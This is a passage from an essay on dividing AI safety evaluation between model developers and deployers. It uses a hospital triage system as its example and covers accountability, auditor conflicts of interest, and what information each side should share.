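The objection about accountability is harder to answer. If a patient dies after the sorter misses her heart attack, the developer can blame the hospital's test, the hospital can blame the developer's test, and the outside physician can blame the small sample. Outsiders may not know whom to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming who did them.

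Kalkar and colleagues propose that when several organisations evaluate a system together, one of them should lead and remain accountable for the evaluation. In their example of an AI tutor for schools, a committee, not the tutor's maker, would choose an evaluator that knows both AI and education, and an independent fund would pay it. The findings would go to the developer, the tutor's maker, schools, teachers and parents, at different levels of detail. Kalkar and colleagues intend the findings to inform whoever has to decide, without settling the decision. Most of the bodies this scheme needs don't exist yet.

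The lead organisation also has to be free of conflicts of interest. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts where one concern was that an organisation might sell services to a developer and later audit it. A testing firm that helped the hospital build its sorter therefore shouldn't lead the evaluation.

Until such arrangements exist, the organisation that makes the decision could be responsible for the evidence behind it. The developer would sign off on releasing the model, and the hospital would sign off on launching the sorter. Each would state which tests it relied on and which harms nobody tested for. The hospital then couldn't claim as an excuse that it had assumed the developer tested for heart attacks.

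Giving all the work to a single public tester would make responsibility even clearer, but that tester would need weapons scientists, psychiatrists and access to every hospital's inbox.

### What the developer and deployer should tell each other

Divided testing works only if the testers exchange what they learn. Kalkar and colleagues separate upstream information, which the developer holds about the model, from downstream information about how people use it. For the hospital's sorter, the developer's handover document would need to cover at least:

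- the version it tested, and how much notice the hospital will get before that version changes
- the harms it tested for, who wrote the tests, which languages and kinds of patient they covered, and which safeguards were on
- the failures it found and hasn't fixed
- the harms it didn't test for, and the uses it advises against
- whom to contact about a fault, and how soon they will reply

The hospital doesn't need the model's design or the questions about pathogens. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that when an evaluation draws on both sides' information, each side gets the findings about its own system without seeing the other's secrets. The experts in Jackson and colleagues' workshop would similarly share general insights from harm models widely and keep detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies.

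In return, the hospital would report:

- what it uses the model for, with the instructions, records and tools it has added
- the emergencies the system missed, and how many emergencies there were in total
- whether a nurse caught each error, and how long that took
- complaints and near misses
- changes it has made since its last test

Kalkar and colleagues note that organisations often don't collect this kind of information, so the hospital should decide before launch what it will record.

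Suppose the hospital reports that the system missed 6 of 40 heart attacks in patients who didn't mention chest pain. The developer can test the model alone on similar invented messages. If the model misses those too, every hospital that uses it needs a warning. If it catches them, the cause is more likely to be in the hospital's instructions or records, which the hospital can check.

For the companion app, the most important item is probably notice of model changes. An update that makes the model slightly more agreeable could undo months of work on how the invented friend responds to delusions, and the company might not notice until users were harmed.

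Somebody also has to pass warnings on to people outside the two organisations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the infrastructure for this is badly needed. It gives the example of an image model that readily produces child sexual abuse imagery. Its training data suppliers should then check their data for real abuse images, and the makers of apps built on the model should check whether their apps can also generate abuse imagery.

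Both sides have reasons to keep quiet. A hospital that reports a missed heart attack creates a document the patient's lawyer could use, and it must also remove personal details from the messages it shares. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral channel that exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

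Developers may be harder to persuade. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive even basic documentation of how developers trained and deployed their models, although developers acknowledge that they rely on such information themselves. A small hospital is unlikely to get more just by asking, so it would need a contract or a law that requires the developer to hand over the document.
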